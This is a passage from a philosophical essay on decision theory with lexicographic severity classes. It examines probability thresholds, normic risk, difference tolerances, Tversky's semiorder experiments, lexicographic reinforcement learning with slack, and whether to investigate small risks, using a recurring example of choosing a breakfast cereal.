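| One outcome for each poisoned pill, one for all the painkillers | 10⁻⁷ | (0, 0) | Permitted |
| One outcome for each pill in the pile | 10⁻⁷ | Undefined | None |

In the last row, every outcome, including the harmless ones, has a probability below the threshold. The agent drops them all, and step 3 then requires dividing zero by zero. Ordinary and lexicographic expected utility avoid this problem because splitting an outcome into parts doesn't change the total.

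We could try grouping equally bad outcomes together. That gives the right answer for ten pills that would each kill one person. But suppose the first pill would kill one person, the second two, and so on up to ten. These outcomes are not equally bad, so we have to separate them, and each then falls below the threshold. The rule therefore forbids handing over a pill in the first case, where the expected number of deaths is 10⁻⁶, but permits it in the second, where it is 5.5 × 10⁻⁶.

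The problem also arises in more realistic cases than the pile of pills. Smith imagines drilling into a wall in a house that has a one in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, which is equally likely to be blue or brown. With a threshold of one in 15,000, you have to take asbestos into account, but you may ignore each color of asbestos individually. *Against the de minimis principle* similarly argues that such thresholds either require us to ignore risks as serious as the sure death of a person or are of no use to ordinary agents with limited information. The first problem arises when someone kills one of ten million people chosen at random. Each named person's death has a probability of 10⁻⁷, so we may ignore every one of those deaths, although someone is certain to die.

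### Thresholds that depend on the other outcomes

Lee-Stronach saw that an agent could end up dropping every outcome of an option, and proposed a threshold based on odds. The agent drops an outcome only if its probability is small compared with that of the option's most likely outcome. The agent therefore always keeps the most likely outcome, so the expected utility is always defined.

The verdicts still depend on how we divide the outcomes. Suppose the pile has a single poisoned pill and the threshold ratio is 2 × 10⁻⁷. If the outcomes are "poison" and "painkiller", poison is about 10⁻⁷ times as likely as a painkiller, so the agent ignores it. If each pill is a separate outcome, all are equally likely, so the agent ignores none of them and is not permitted to hand over a pill.

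Dividing up the outcomes can make this much worse. We can keep the poisoned pill as one outcome and divide each painkiller outcome into ten million smaller ones, according to the exact moment your hand closes on the pill and the exact angle of your wrist. The poisoned pill is now the most likely single outcome, and each of the others is only 10⁻⁷ times as likely. The agent ignores all the others and concludes that handing over a pill is certain to kill. Smith proves that, given a rich enough set of possibilities, we can do this for any outcome with a positive probability.

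### Abnormality instead of probability

Smith thinks these failures arise because probability is the wrong basis for deciding which outcomes to ignore. If we divide an outcome into more specific ones, we also divide its probability. He imagines someone spending an hour without protection in a quarantine ward, with an 80 per cent chance of infection. The chance of infection in any given second is about one in 4,500. Someone who ignored the chance in every second because it seemed small enough would ignore the entire 80 per cent risk.

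His alternative is normic risk, which measures how abnormal an outcome would be, in the sense of how much explanation it would need. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car kills someone on a short trip, something must explain it, such as failed brakes or a pedestrian running into the road. If someone catches a disease in the first second in the ward, nothing special needs explaining, and the same is true of every other second. Each outcome gets a rank, with 0 for the most normal. A group of outcomes is as abnormal as its least abnormal member:

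ab(X or Y) = the lower of ab(X) and ab(Y).

The agent drops outcomes whose rank is above a chosen limit, then uses ordinary probabilities for the rest. At least one outcome of every option has rank 0, so the agent can never drop all of an option's outcomes. Dividing outcomes can still change the verdict at first, but Smith proves that beyond a certain point it makes no difference.

In the pile of pills, picking one pill at random needs no more explanation than picking any other. Poisoning is therefore never abnormal enough to ignore, and you may not hand over a pill even if only one in a billion is poisoned. You may still make the drive. Many people would accept both verdicts, since they would drive to the pharmacy for a friend but would not get the painkillers by pointing a revolver at someone, even if it were picked at random from a vast collection with only one loaded. Smith also uses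 the distinction against a common argument for continuity. The argument is that people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 will cross a street to pick up a $10 note, so they do accept such gambles. On the normic view the cases differ, because being hit by a car would need an explanation and losing a lottery would not.

Normic risk is a good account of how people think about risk, but it's less convincing as a rule for someone who puts lives above everything else. A billion drives, each with a one in a hundred million chance of killing someone, would cause about ten deaths. Handing out a billion pills from piles with one poisoned pill in a billion would cause about one death. Yet normic risk permits the drives and forbids the pills, which should trouble someone who sorts outcomes into severity classes because deaths matter so much.

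Smith also admits that an outcome can be probable and still need a lot of explanation, so the agent might be entitled to ignore something quite likely to happen. He suggests a stricter limit when the stakes are high and calls the remaining difficulty troubling. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers three other objections from Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson and outlines ways to modify the theory.

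### Parfit's nuclear engineers

All these proposals assume that ignoring some risks is acceptable in principle. Parfit denied this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he listed ignoring small chances as one of five mistakes in "moral mathematics". A tiny chance may be negligible in ordinary life, but he argued that we should not ignore it when the stakes are very high or when people will take the chance very many times.

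He imagined nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. Each component in a reactor might then have a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With a hundred reactors and a thousand such components in each, people would be taking that chance 100,000 times a day. If the failures are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe within ten days would be about 63 per cent.

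Parfit's point about repetition also applies to everyday acts such as eating breakfast. If every breakfast carried an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the universe, and everyone ignored that chance, the universe would have less than an even chance of lasting four months. A defender of thresholds could reply that the threshold should apply to the policy of eating such breakfasts rather than to each breakfast. But Huemer tested this reply on criminal trials, and it faces the same problem here of deciding whose acts to count.

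His point about high stakes leaves even less room for a threshold. The stakes are always very high when the top class is involved. If we may never ignore a chance when the stakes are that high, the threshold can never serve its whole purpose, which was to remove top-class outcomes. Anyone who accepts both this point and absolute priorities must accept zero tolerance.

Never ignoring a chance when the stakes are high also has a drawback, and severity classes make it worse. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith describes a stranger who demands your wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike if you refuse. You don't believe him, but you can't quite rule it out. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth and the strike would kill several billion people, keeping the wallet leads to several expected deaths. An ordinary maximiser should hand it over. An agent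 with severity classes should do so at any probability above zero, if refusing has no offsetting effect on the top class. With a threshold below which chances are ignored, you can keep your wallet.

### A one per cent risk on both sides

Even if we could find a satisfactory threshold, it would not help with the original problem, because it applies to the probability of an outcome and the problem came from the difference between two options. In the trade-off case where both options carry a 1 per cent risk, the risks are far above one in five million, so the agent ignores neither. It still has to choose A, because B's risk is higher by 10⁻¹².

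We could try treating the extra risk as a separate outcome, "a catastrophe that happens only because of choosing B". Its probability is 10⁻¹², so the agent may drop it. But if that is legitimate, the agent can also divide the whole 1 per cent risk into ten billion outcomes of 10⁻¹² each and ignore catastrophe entirely. And the manoeuvre fails even on its own terms. After dropping the extra outcome, the agent has to rescale B's remaining probabilities, which raises the probability of the ordinary catastrophe:

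0.01 / (1 − 10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.01 + 10⁻¹⁴.

B is still riskier than A, now by one in a hundred trillion, and that is enough to decide the choice.

Rescaling can also create a difference where none existed. Suppose option C carries exactly the same 1 per cent risk of catastrophe as A, and also a one-in-a-trillion chance of a pleasant surprise. On the full probabilities, the two tie in the top class and C is better in the next. But if the agent drops the surprise and rescales, C's risk of catastrophe rises to 0.01 + 10⁻¹⁴, and the agent has to choose A. We could prevent this by adding the dropped probability to that of an ordinary day instead of spreading it over all the remaining outcomes. A and B would then also tie in the top class, but only if we had described the extra risk as a separate outcome.

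### When both risks fall below the threshold

The threshold does have an effect when both risks are small. In a trade-off case, the agent ignores the risk of catastrophe in both options and chooses the more enjoyable one, which is the verdict most people want. The result is worse in sole-difference cases. A medicine with a fatal risk of 10⁻⁷ and an otherwise identical one with a fatal risk of 10⁻¹² both score (0, 0), so a doctor may prescribe either, although the first is a hundred thousand times more dangerous and the second stochastically dominates it. Smith adopted utility lists to stop the theory from permitting every medicine, and the threshold brings that problem back for small risks.

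If one option's risk is just below the threshold and the other's is just above it, a gap of 10⁻¹² again decides the choice. The option below the threshold scores zero in the top class and the option above it scores about −2 × 10⁻⁷, a difference that no amount of enjoyment can outweigh.

A natural way to fix the medicines case is to break ties using the full probabilities. The agent compares the options with the improbable outcomes left out and, if the lists match in every class, compares them again with every outcome included. The doctor then has to prescribe the safer medicine. The rule is still transitive, because each option has a fixed place in both comparisons. Smith does not propose this tie-breaker. He holds that agents may ignore small risks but don't have to, so his theory allows but does not require the doctor to choose the safer medicine.

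The tie-break solves the simplest case, but it doesn't apply if the options differ at all in a lower class. If the more dangerous medicine tastes very slightly of strawberry and the patient likes strawberry, the lists no longer match, and the doctor has to prescribe the more dangerous one. Below the threshold, the order of the classes is in effect reversed, because a difference in the risk to life affects the choice only when the medicines are equal in taste.

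The tie-break doesn't fully restore dominance either. Suppose the choice is between the pile with ten pills that would each kill one person and the pile whose ten pills would kill from one to ten people. The first is clearly better, because the chance of drawing poison is the same and the result is never worse. But if we group outcomes that are equally bad, the first pile scores (−10⁻⁶, 0) and the second scores (0, 0). The tie-break doesn't apply because the scores aren't tied, so the agent draws from the second, deadlier pile.

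The repaired rule must also violate independence, since it keeps a complete and transitive ranking but lets lower classes override small differences in the top class. Suppose A is perfectly safe, while B has a 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ risk of catastrophe and brings a unit of enjoyment. B's risk is below the threshold, so the agent ignores it and chooses B. Now add to both options a background risk of 10⁻⁷ that the agent cannot affect. A's total risk is 10⁻⁷, which is still below the threshold, but B's is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is above it. The agent switches to A, although B adds almost exactly the same risk as before.

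So whether Brown may ignore what he has heard about the granola maker depends on how likely the universe is to end for reasons unrelated to his choice. If he puts that probability above one in five million, the threshold does not let him ignore the rumour about the oil company, and his choice of breakfast still depends on it.

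## Treating small differences between options as ties

Brown wants to ignore the difference between the two bowls, whatever the risk that the universe will end for other reasons. He could do this by putting the limit on the difference itself. An agent with a difference tolerance chooses a margin m and compares two options like this:

1. Subtract one option's expected utility in the top class from the other's.
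2. If the gap is m or more, choose the option that is better in the top class.
3. If the gap is smaller than m, count the options as tied in the top class and compare them in the next one.

Suppose m is 10⁻⁹. In the trade-off case where the options share a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, their total risks differ by 10⁻¹². This is less than m, so they tie and the agent chooses B for its enjoyment. The shared risk cancels out in the first step, as it would if it were 50 per cent. The agent also never ignores an outcome, so it doesn't matter how finely we divide the outcomes.

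The drive to the pharmacy carries a risk of 10⁻⁸, so it needs a larger margin. Like a threshold on outcomes, a margin would require a doctor to prescribe the slightly deadlier of two medicines if it tasted better.

### The employer who ignores three points

Psychologists have studied this rule as a description of how people choose. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, imagines an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than three points, the employer hires the one with the higher score. Otherwise the employer treats them as equally intelligent and hires the more experienced one. Tversky thought the rule was especially appealing when information about the more important factor is unreliable. Brown gives a similar reason for ignoring the rumour about the oil company.

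Tversky called this structure a lexicographic semiorder. He credited the idea of a semiorder to Luce, who published it in 1956. In a semiorder, one option ranks above another only if the difference is large enough to notice. Given three options, someone may be unable to tell the first from the second or the second from the third, but still be able to tell the first from the third.

To find out whether people choose this way, Tversky offered Harvard undergraduates pairs of gambles from this list:

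| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The students saw the prizes as numbers but the chances of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the gamble with the better chance when comparing a with e. Eight of 18 students did so in a preliminary session. He invited those eight back for five weekly sessions, in which they faced every pair 20 times.

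Six of the eight students had intransitive preferences, meaning that their majority choices formed a cycle. The first student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but also chose e over a 85 per cent of the time. Statistical tests rejected transitivity for five students and the lexicographic semiorder for only one. The students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

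In a second experiment, Tversky asked 15 students, again selected for choosing in this way, to judge college applicants on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. About 31 per cent of the triples of applicants produced intransitive choices. The best-fitting transitive model predicted 20 per cent, and the semiorder 30 per cent. One student blamed his circular choices on a mistake. When Tversky explained the semiorder to him, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

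Tversky selected his participants, so his experiments cannot be used to estimate how common such choices are, and he did not claim that they could. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, wrote that even the narrower result remained controversial because Tversky's analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered his data and concluded that there was still no unambiguous evidence of intransitivity. Birnbaum (2010) tested a variant of the semiorder and found that very few people showed the intransitive pattern it predicts. People may therefore follow the rule less often than Tversky's students seemed to, but anyone who does follow it can end up making circular choices.

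### Three breakfasts in a circle

Suppose Brown adds toast to the menu, and the three breakfasts compare as follows.

| Breakfast | Added risk of catastrophe | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0 | 0 |
| Cereal | 0.6m | 1 |
| Granola | 1.2m | 2 |

Cereal is riskier than toast by 0.6m, which is within the margin m, so Brown prefers cereal because he enjoys it more. For the same reason, he prefers granola to cereal. But granola is riskier than toast by 1.2m, which is more than m, so he prefers toast to granola. Whichever breakfast he considers, he prefers one of the others. A smaller margin doesn't help, because we can always find three options whose risks differ by proportionally less. Unlike the cycles that come from indeterminate comparisons, this one arises even if all his credences are precise.

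The rule also violates independence. Suppose Brown has to choose between toast and granola, but a fair coin will decide whether he gets his choice or has to skip breakfast. The coin halves the gap in risk from 1.2m to 0.6m, so he chooses granola. If the coin then lands in his favour, the gap returns to 1.2m and he wants toast.

Tversky proved that, for a large family of rules, we can't fix the problem by replacing the sharp cut-off at m with a gradual one, in which small differences in the top class count for less than their full size. These rules apply an increasing function to the difference between two options on each dimension and add up the results. With three or more dimensions, such a rule is transitive only if all the functions are linear, so that a difference twice as large always counts twice as much. The rule is then a weighted sum, which is Archimedean. With two dimensions, the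 functions can be curved, but only if they are the same apart from a change of scale. The curves then cancel, and the rule gives the same verdicts as a weighted sum. The lexicographic semiorder is a limiting case of this family, in which one function is flat near zero and then jumps.

Instead of comparing options in pairs, Brown could look at the whole menu, keep every option within m of the safest, and choose the most enjoyable of those. When all three breakfasts are available, he keeps toast and cereal and chooses cereal. But if the toast runs out, cereal becomes the safest option, granola is within m of it, and he chooses granola. So he takes a greater risk because an option he wasn't going to choose is gone. Lexical filtering violates the same principle about smaller menus, but here the violation would be easy to exploit, because a shopkeeper who wanted to sell granola could just hide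 the bread.

Brown could also round every risk down to a multiple of m. Toast and cereal would both count as 0 and granola as m, so he would rank cereal first, toast second and granola third, whatever was on the menu. This ranking is transitive, but a tiny difference can matter again. A risk of 0.9999m rounds down to 0 and a risk of 1.0001m rounds down to m, so a gap of 0.0002m settles the choice. Whether an option's risk falls just below or just above a multiple of m may also depend on the background risk, which Brown was trying to ignore.

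### A billion small concessions

Even if none of Brown's choices form a cycle, the risks he ignores can add up. Let m be 10⁻⁹ again, and suppose an agent accepts an extra risk of 0.6m in each of a billion independent choices. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 6 × 10⁻¹⁰)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e⁻⁰·⁶ ≈ 0.45, where n = 10⁹.

The agent ends up running a 45 per cent risk of disaster for a billion small pleasures, although it would never have accepted that risk in a single choice. Thresholds on outcomes have the same weakness when people take small chances many times.

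This calculation assumes that the more enjoyable option is always the riskier one. If enjoyment were unrelated to risk, the agent would choose the riskier option about half the time, and the chance of at least one disaster would be about 26 per cent.

The 0.6m is a difference in expected values, so the agent has already averaged over its doubts. Such small differences are therefore not just noise that would average out over a billion choices.

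A person who eats three meals a day for 80 years makes 87,600 choices about food, far fewer than a billion, and together they would add a risk of about one in 19,000. But if eight billion people each accepted an independent extra risk of 0.6m at breakfast, the chance of at least one disaster that morning would be over 99 per cent.

Small concessions can also add up to a larger risk on a single occasion. A granola maker might change its recipe every year, each time making the granola crunchier and adding 0.6m to the risk of each bowl. A customer who compares each new recipe only with the last one would accept every change. After a thousand changes, a single bowl would carry an extra risk of 600m.

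### Who gets how much of the risk?

To prevent this, we could apply the tolerance to a whole plan. The agent would add up the risk in each plan, keep only the plans whose total exceeds the safest plan's by no more than a set budget, and choose the most enjoyable of those. This rules out a plan with a billion concessions if the budget is one in a billion. A budget of one in ten thousand for the risk of killing someone would cover about ten thousand drives to the pharmacy.

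An agent that wants to get the most enjoyment out of its risk budget will use it on the risks that bring the most enjoyment for their size. In effect, it sets a minimum ratio of enjoyment to risk and accepts only the risks that meet it. Within the budget it behaves very much like an Archimedean agent, except that the minimum ratio depends on the size of the budget and the other risks available.

With universal destruction, we also have to decide who shares the budget. If each of eight billion people had a separate budget of one in a billion and used all of it on independent risks, the universe would almost certainly end. If they instead divided a single budget of one in a billion equally, each person's lifetime share would be 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁹. When Brown heard who owned the granola maker, the expected difference in risk between his two bowls was 9 × 10⁻¹⁹. One bowl of granola would therefore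 use up about seven times his lifetime share, so he would have to eat the cereal.

That leaves nothing for future generations. If they get shares too, everyone's share shrinks further, to zero if there is no limit on how many people will ever live. Brown also can't know how much of the budget others have already used. Huemer's juries had a similar difficulty.

### Reinforcement learning with slack

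A commenter on Brown's post predicted that nobody would ever have a coherent theory of agency with severity classes, but offered to reconsider if shown the beginnings of one, such as a reasonable analysis of reinforcement learning for these preferences. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Researchers have worked on lexicographic versions since at least 1998, and many of their algorithms include a difference tolerance, called slack.

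Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, introduced slack because they found a strict ordering too rigid. It would not allow, for example, a large saving in cost for a minimal risk. Their algorithm plans for an agent that already knows the probabilities. In each situation it works like this:

1. For each action, calculate the total future reward in the top class, multiplying the reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay.
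2. Keep the actions whose totals are within a slack η of the best.
3. Do the same for the next class, considering only the actions that remain, and so on down.

This applies the menu rule from Brown's breakfast at every step. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses the same kind of filter, with no slack in the last class.

An agent that uses the slack at every step can lose up to η + γη + γ²η + …, or η / (1 − γ). Wray and colleagues set η to (1 − γ)δ, where δ is the total loss the agent is willing to accept, and proved that the total loss then stays within δ. With γ at 0.99, the slack at each step is a hundredth of the total, and it shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. This gives a risk budget for a whole plan, but discounting makes distant losses count for less. With γ at 0.99, a catastrophe a thousand steps away counts for about 0.00004 of an immediate one, which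 someone who puts catastrophe in the top class would be unlikely to accept.

They tried the algorithm on road maps from ten cities, with a car that could drive itself on larger roads. When the driver was alert, the algorithm put a short journey first but could give up ten seconds of expected travel time to use more of those roads. They also proved that the algorithm settles on a single solution if errors in one group of situations do not keep disturbing the others. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, object that slacks small enough for the guarantee are generally too small to reflect what users want.

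Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that have to learn how their environment works. Their agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value in every class, applies the same kind of filter with a tolerance τ, and updates the estimates after each step. They proved that it eventually learns the lexicographically best behaviour if the environment is finite, the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, and τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions. The tolerance stops errors in the estimates from separating actions that are really tied, but it must be small enough not to hide any real difference.

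Taken literally, the condition on τ rules out exact ties, because a tie is a gap of zero and τ must be positive. The top class alone would then determine every action, as in the collapse argument. Skalse and colleagues presumably mean the smallest nonzero gap, since they discuss actions with equal values elsewhere.

For larger tolerances, they proved that the agent eventually loses at most τ / (1 − γ) in the top class, and they gave an example in which it loses exactly that much. The same limit holds for the second class, but they showed that it isn't guaranteed for the third class or below without further assumptions. Even where the limit holds, the agent's choices can still depend on the menu.

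More recent work comes closer to what the commenter asked for. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extended Hausner's theorem to agents that act over time. They identified a simple condition under which representing an agent's preferences requires a list of two rewards instead of one, and showed that the best behaviour for such agents keeps many of the desirable properties it has with a single reward. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) covers a simpler setting of repeated choices. Its guaranteed limit on the reward lost while learning grows with the number of choices made at the same rate as for an agent with one objective.

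The commenter was therefore too pessimistic about the mathematics, at least for agents that follow a strict ordering. But these results do not refute the commenter's other claim, that such an agent would in practice consider only its top class. Brown also could not use the algorithm of Skalse and colleagues to learn which breakfast is safer, because he would have to live through the destruction of the universe infinitely many times.

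## Whether to investigate before choosing

Brown could learn more about his breakfast options before choosing, for instance by finding out who owns the cereal company. A commenter in the LessWrong thread thought that his priorities oblige him to. If two options look exactly equal in the top class, the commenter argued, researching them until they no longer look equal is worth more than acting on anything less important. Brown replied that although he makes this choice every day, the research would never be worth the time, because other choices have effects on universal destruction that a human mind can measure. A second commenter answered that any connection Brown already knows about should still determine his choice.

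Brown and the second commenter can both be right, because Brown was talking about whether to do research and the commenter was talking about what to eat.

### What an answer would be worth

Decision theorists value evidence by how much they expect it to improve a choice. If u₁(a) is the top-class utility of option a, and e is what the agent might learn, then in the top class

value of information = E[maxₐ E(u₁(a) | e)] − maxₐ E(u₁(a)).

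The second term is the best expected score available now. For the first term, we suppose the agent learns e and then picks whichever option looks best, and we average the resulting expected score over everything it might learn. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) uses the same calculation for public health policy. They point out that information has value only if it changes the decision, and that the value of perfect information, which removes all uncertainty, is an upper limit on the value of any real study.

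Suppose again that Brown is 51 per cent confident that granola is riskier and 49 per cent confident that cereal is, with a difference of 10⁻¹² either way. If the safer bowl scores 0, then cereal has an expected score of −4.9 × 10⁻¹³ and granola −5.1 × 10⁻¹³. If he learned which bowl was safer, he would always score 0, so the information is worth

0 − (−4.9 × 10⁻¹³) = 4.9 × 10⁻¹³.

Choosing the wrong bowl would lose him at most 10⁻¹². Information about the difference can be worth at most half of that, a limit it reaches when his evidence is evenly balanced. So the first commenter was right that an exact tie is a good reason to look further, if looking has no downside.

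I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds the same idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Roughly, an agent that has looked at the evidence can still do what it would have done without it, so looking cannot make its best plan worse. That holds for both single utilities and utility lists. However, *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result does not extend to imprecise credences, which is why the agent with the flood barrier would pay to stay ignorant.

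Suppose Brown could spend the hour his research would take on work that lowers the risk of universal destruction by 10⁻¹⁰. That reduction is about two hundred times as large as the gain from learning which bowl is safer, and both gains are in the top class. The strict ordering itself therefore rules out the research.

Brown's remark that he makes the choice every day weakens his case. Jackson and colleagues multiply the value of information by the number of people the decision will affect, and we can multiply it by the number of breakfasts. If one hour of research could settle which bowl is safer for the next sixty years, it would improve about 21,900 breakfasts and be worth about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, a hundred times as much as the other work, so Brown would have to do it. He can reply that an hour is very unlikely to settle the matter, and if the chance is below about one per cent, the other work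 is better. A trial on breakfast eaters would take millions of years, and he would learn about only one link in the chain from an hour of reading company reports. If the difference is closer to 10⁻¹⁸, even a certain answer would be worth only about 10⁻¹⁴ over sixty years, so he should do the other work.

### Why the cereal still wins

In the earlier case, where research helps with only one breakfast, Brown has three plans to choose from. The top-class scores are in units of 10⁻¹², measured relative to a morning on which he does the other work and happens to eat the safer bowl. Granola is one unit crunchier than cereal.

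| Plan | Top class | Crunchiness |
|---|---|---|
| Do an hour's research, then eat the safer bowl | −100 | 0.49 |
| Eat cereal and do the other work | −0.49 | 0 |
| Eat granola and do the other work | −0.51 | 1 |

Research ranks last by a wide margin, as Brown claimed, but the same rule ranks the cereal first. If his evidence were evenly balanced, the second and third plans would both score −0.5 in the top class, and he could eat the granola. Only research could break that tie, and he has better things to do, so his argument about time would let him both stop investigating and choose by crunchiness. If the evidence leans at all, the argument gives him a reason to stop investigating but no reason to choose by crunchiness.

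Medical statisticians also treat choosing and investigating as separate decisions. In an example from *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues, 2023), a statistician has to catch a train and can take either of two buses. On past data, the downtown bus arrives in time on 70 per cent of trips and the crosstown bus on 67 per cent, a difference far from statistically significant. The statistician should still take the downtown bus, even if the gap were only half a percentage point. Whether to collect more data on bus times is a separate question to consider after the journey. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* likewise says that a choice between two treatments should depend only on their average net benefits, whether or not the difference is significant.

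Vickers and colleagues assume the buses are otherwise equal. For most real decisions, they put every benefit and harm on one scale and compare the totals, so a much better view could make up for being half a percentage point less likely to catch the train. Someone who sorts outcomes into severity classes can't make that trade if catching the train is in a higher class than the view.

The rumour about the oil company shows even more clearly that the two decisions are separate. Brown knows who owns the granola maker, but he thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the cereal maker has a similar owner. Finding out about the cereal maker would have no value in the top class, because cereal is safer than granola if its maker has no such owner and just as safe if it does. He would gain only a one in ten chance of learning that the bowls are tied, which would allow him to eat the granola. He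 shouldn't spend even a second on that if he could use the second to reduce the risk of catastrophe. So he should neither look into the cereal maker nor eat the granola.

### Estimates that nobody has made

Brown could move from "don't investigate" to "choose by taste" by saying that he has never estimated the difference, so he has no estimate to act on.

The time it takes to think gives this some support. If an hour of his time is worth a 10⁻¹⁰ reduction in risk, a second is worth about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The two bowls differ in expected risk by less than that, 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so if it would take him a second to work out that he leans towards cereal, he shouldn't bother.

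This excuse works only until he has had the thought. Once someone has told him about the oil company and he can see which option it favors, he has already spent the time, and acting on the information takes no more. He can't keep the excuse by refusing to listen, because on Good's argument an agent with precise credences has no reason to turn down free evidence. Similarly, a doctor who leaves a warning label unread to avoid forming an opinion about a drug is not then free to choose between drugs by taste.

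Brown himself thought the excuse applied only to agents with limited resources. With infinite computing power and time, he wrote, we should focus on the most severe effects of every decision. He added that such power would eliminate empirical uncertainty, but a commenter corrected him. Some things cannot be computed because the information is missing, so learning theory treats the amount of data an agent needs separately from the amount of computation. An agent with unlimited computing power could therefore still be unsure which bowl was safer, but it would know without effort which bowl its evidence favored, and it would have to eat from that one.

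The excuse is also incomplete, because if Brown has no estimate, the first entries in his utility lists are missing rather than equal. He would need a further rule that lets him go on to the next class when the first entry is missing. Lexical filtering is such a rule for indeterminate comparisons, but he would have to accept its drawbacks as well.

### Breakfast as a means

The granola may still be better in the top class, because Brown may work better after a breakfast he enjoys, and his work lowers the risk of universal destruction. To offset an extra risk of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the granola only has to add 0.72 seconds' worth of useful work that morning, and it is easy to believe that a pleasant breakfast does at least that much.

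Magnus Vinding, who writes on the ethics of suffering, defends ordinary life along similar lines. Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, considers the view that preventing extreme suffering takes priority over preventing any amount of mild suffering. Critics object that people who hold this view would have to put all their resources into a very narrow range of projects, much as Huemer's donors must give everything to art. Vinding replies that the best use of the next dollar may be narrow, but reducing extreme suffering takes the efforts of a whole society. It takes knowledge of subjects from mathematics to sociology, political work at every level, and better cooperation. If everyone moved into the cause that looks best today, other causes would soon become more urgent. Even someone who works on a single cause needs a wide range of skills and may have to explore several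 causes before settling on one.

He also answers the charge that such people would ignore mild suffering. They still count it as bad when other things are equal, so if they were wholly uncertain how an act would affect extreme suffering, they would have reason to relieve the mild suffering. He accepts for the sake of argument that other things are virtually never equal, and gives two further reasons not to ignore it. People who get used to ignoring mild suffering may come to ignore worse suffering too. And we often can't tell how badly someone is suffering. Severe depression may look mild, and patients who wake in agony during an operation can appear unconscious.

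Vinding's example is a choice between helping a billion small beings, each with a 10 per cent chance of being capable of extreme suffering, and a million larger ones, each with a 51 per cent chance. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the first contains 100 million beings capable of extreme suffering in expectation, and the second only 510,000. Rounding the 10 per cent down to zero because each small being probably can't suffer that much would be a mistake.

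The same reasoning can reverse the conclusion about driving to the pharmacy. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that your friend's headache is about to become extreme pain, and that the painkillers would prevent it. If such pain is in the same top class as death and counts for more than a hundredth of a death, then within that class the expected benefit of fetching the painkillers outweighs the one in a hundred million risk of killing someone. Vinding's view allows this, since it doesn't put extreme suffering above premature death.

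Most people would welcome these verdicts, but the reasons behind them are odd. Your friend's headache counts because it might be something worse, and Brown's enjoyment counts because it makes him more productive. If the granola took a minute longer to chew, he would lose about 1.7 × 10⁻¹² in useful work, more than eighty times the difference in risk between the bowls, and he would have to choose whatever he could eat fastest. Someone who was sure that the headache would stay mild, and that relieving it would have no wider effects, would still have to stay at home. Apart from the case of complete uncertainty, Vinding's replies rely on everyday acts having effects in the top severity class. This makes the choices that severity classes require look much more normal, but a lower class still can't outweigh anything in the top one.

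### A policy for small choices

Brown might instead defend checking as a habit. Suppose he makes a hundred small choices a day and could spend ten seconds checking each one for links to catastrophe. That would take about 17 minutes, which is worth a risk reduction of 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹. If each check made him 51 per cent confident about which option was safer, and the options differed in risk by 10⁻¹², following it would reduce the risk by an average of 10⁻¹⁴ compared with choosing by taste, assuming that taste is unrelated to risk. A hundred checks would then reduce the risk by 10⁻¹², which is 1/28 of what the time is worth. Ignoring such differences therefore does better in the top class than checking every choice.

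But a third policy looks better than both. Brown could decide never to check, but still avoid the riskier option whenever he already knows which one it is. That takes no extra time, and it brings back the second commenter's point about known facts. Brown can reply that making exceptions has drawbacks too. If eating cereal this morning because of the rumour made him worry for even one extra second about some later meal, he would lose more than he had saved. This reply is reasonable for people, who can't switch a habit on and off without side effects. But an agent that can would be knowingly choosing a worse outcome in the top class if it followed the policy without exceptions.

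The policy also needs a reason to favour taste, because choosing the blander option every time would be just as quick, and safer if pleasant things tend to be slightly riskier. If the more enjoyable option is the riskier one 51 per cent of the time, the risk over a hundred choices is 2 × 10⁻¹² higher when choosing by taste than when choosing the bland option. That is equivalent to only 72 seconds of Brown's work, and a day of dull choices would probably lose him more working time than that by lowering his energy and mood. So the habit makes sense if we combine it with the argument that enjoyment is useful. Neither argument gives the habit much support for someone with no useful work to do, since that person loses nothing in the top class by investigating every breakfast and gains nothing there by being cheerful.

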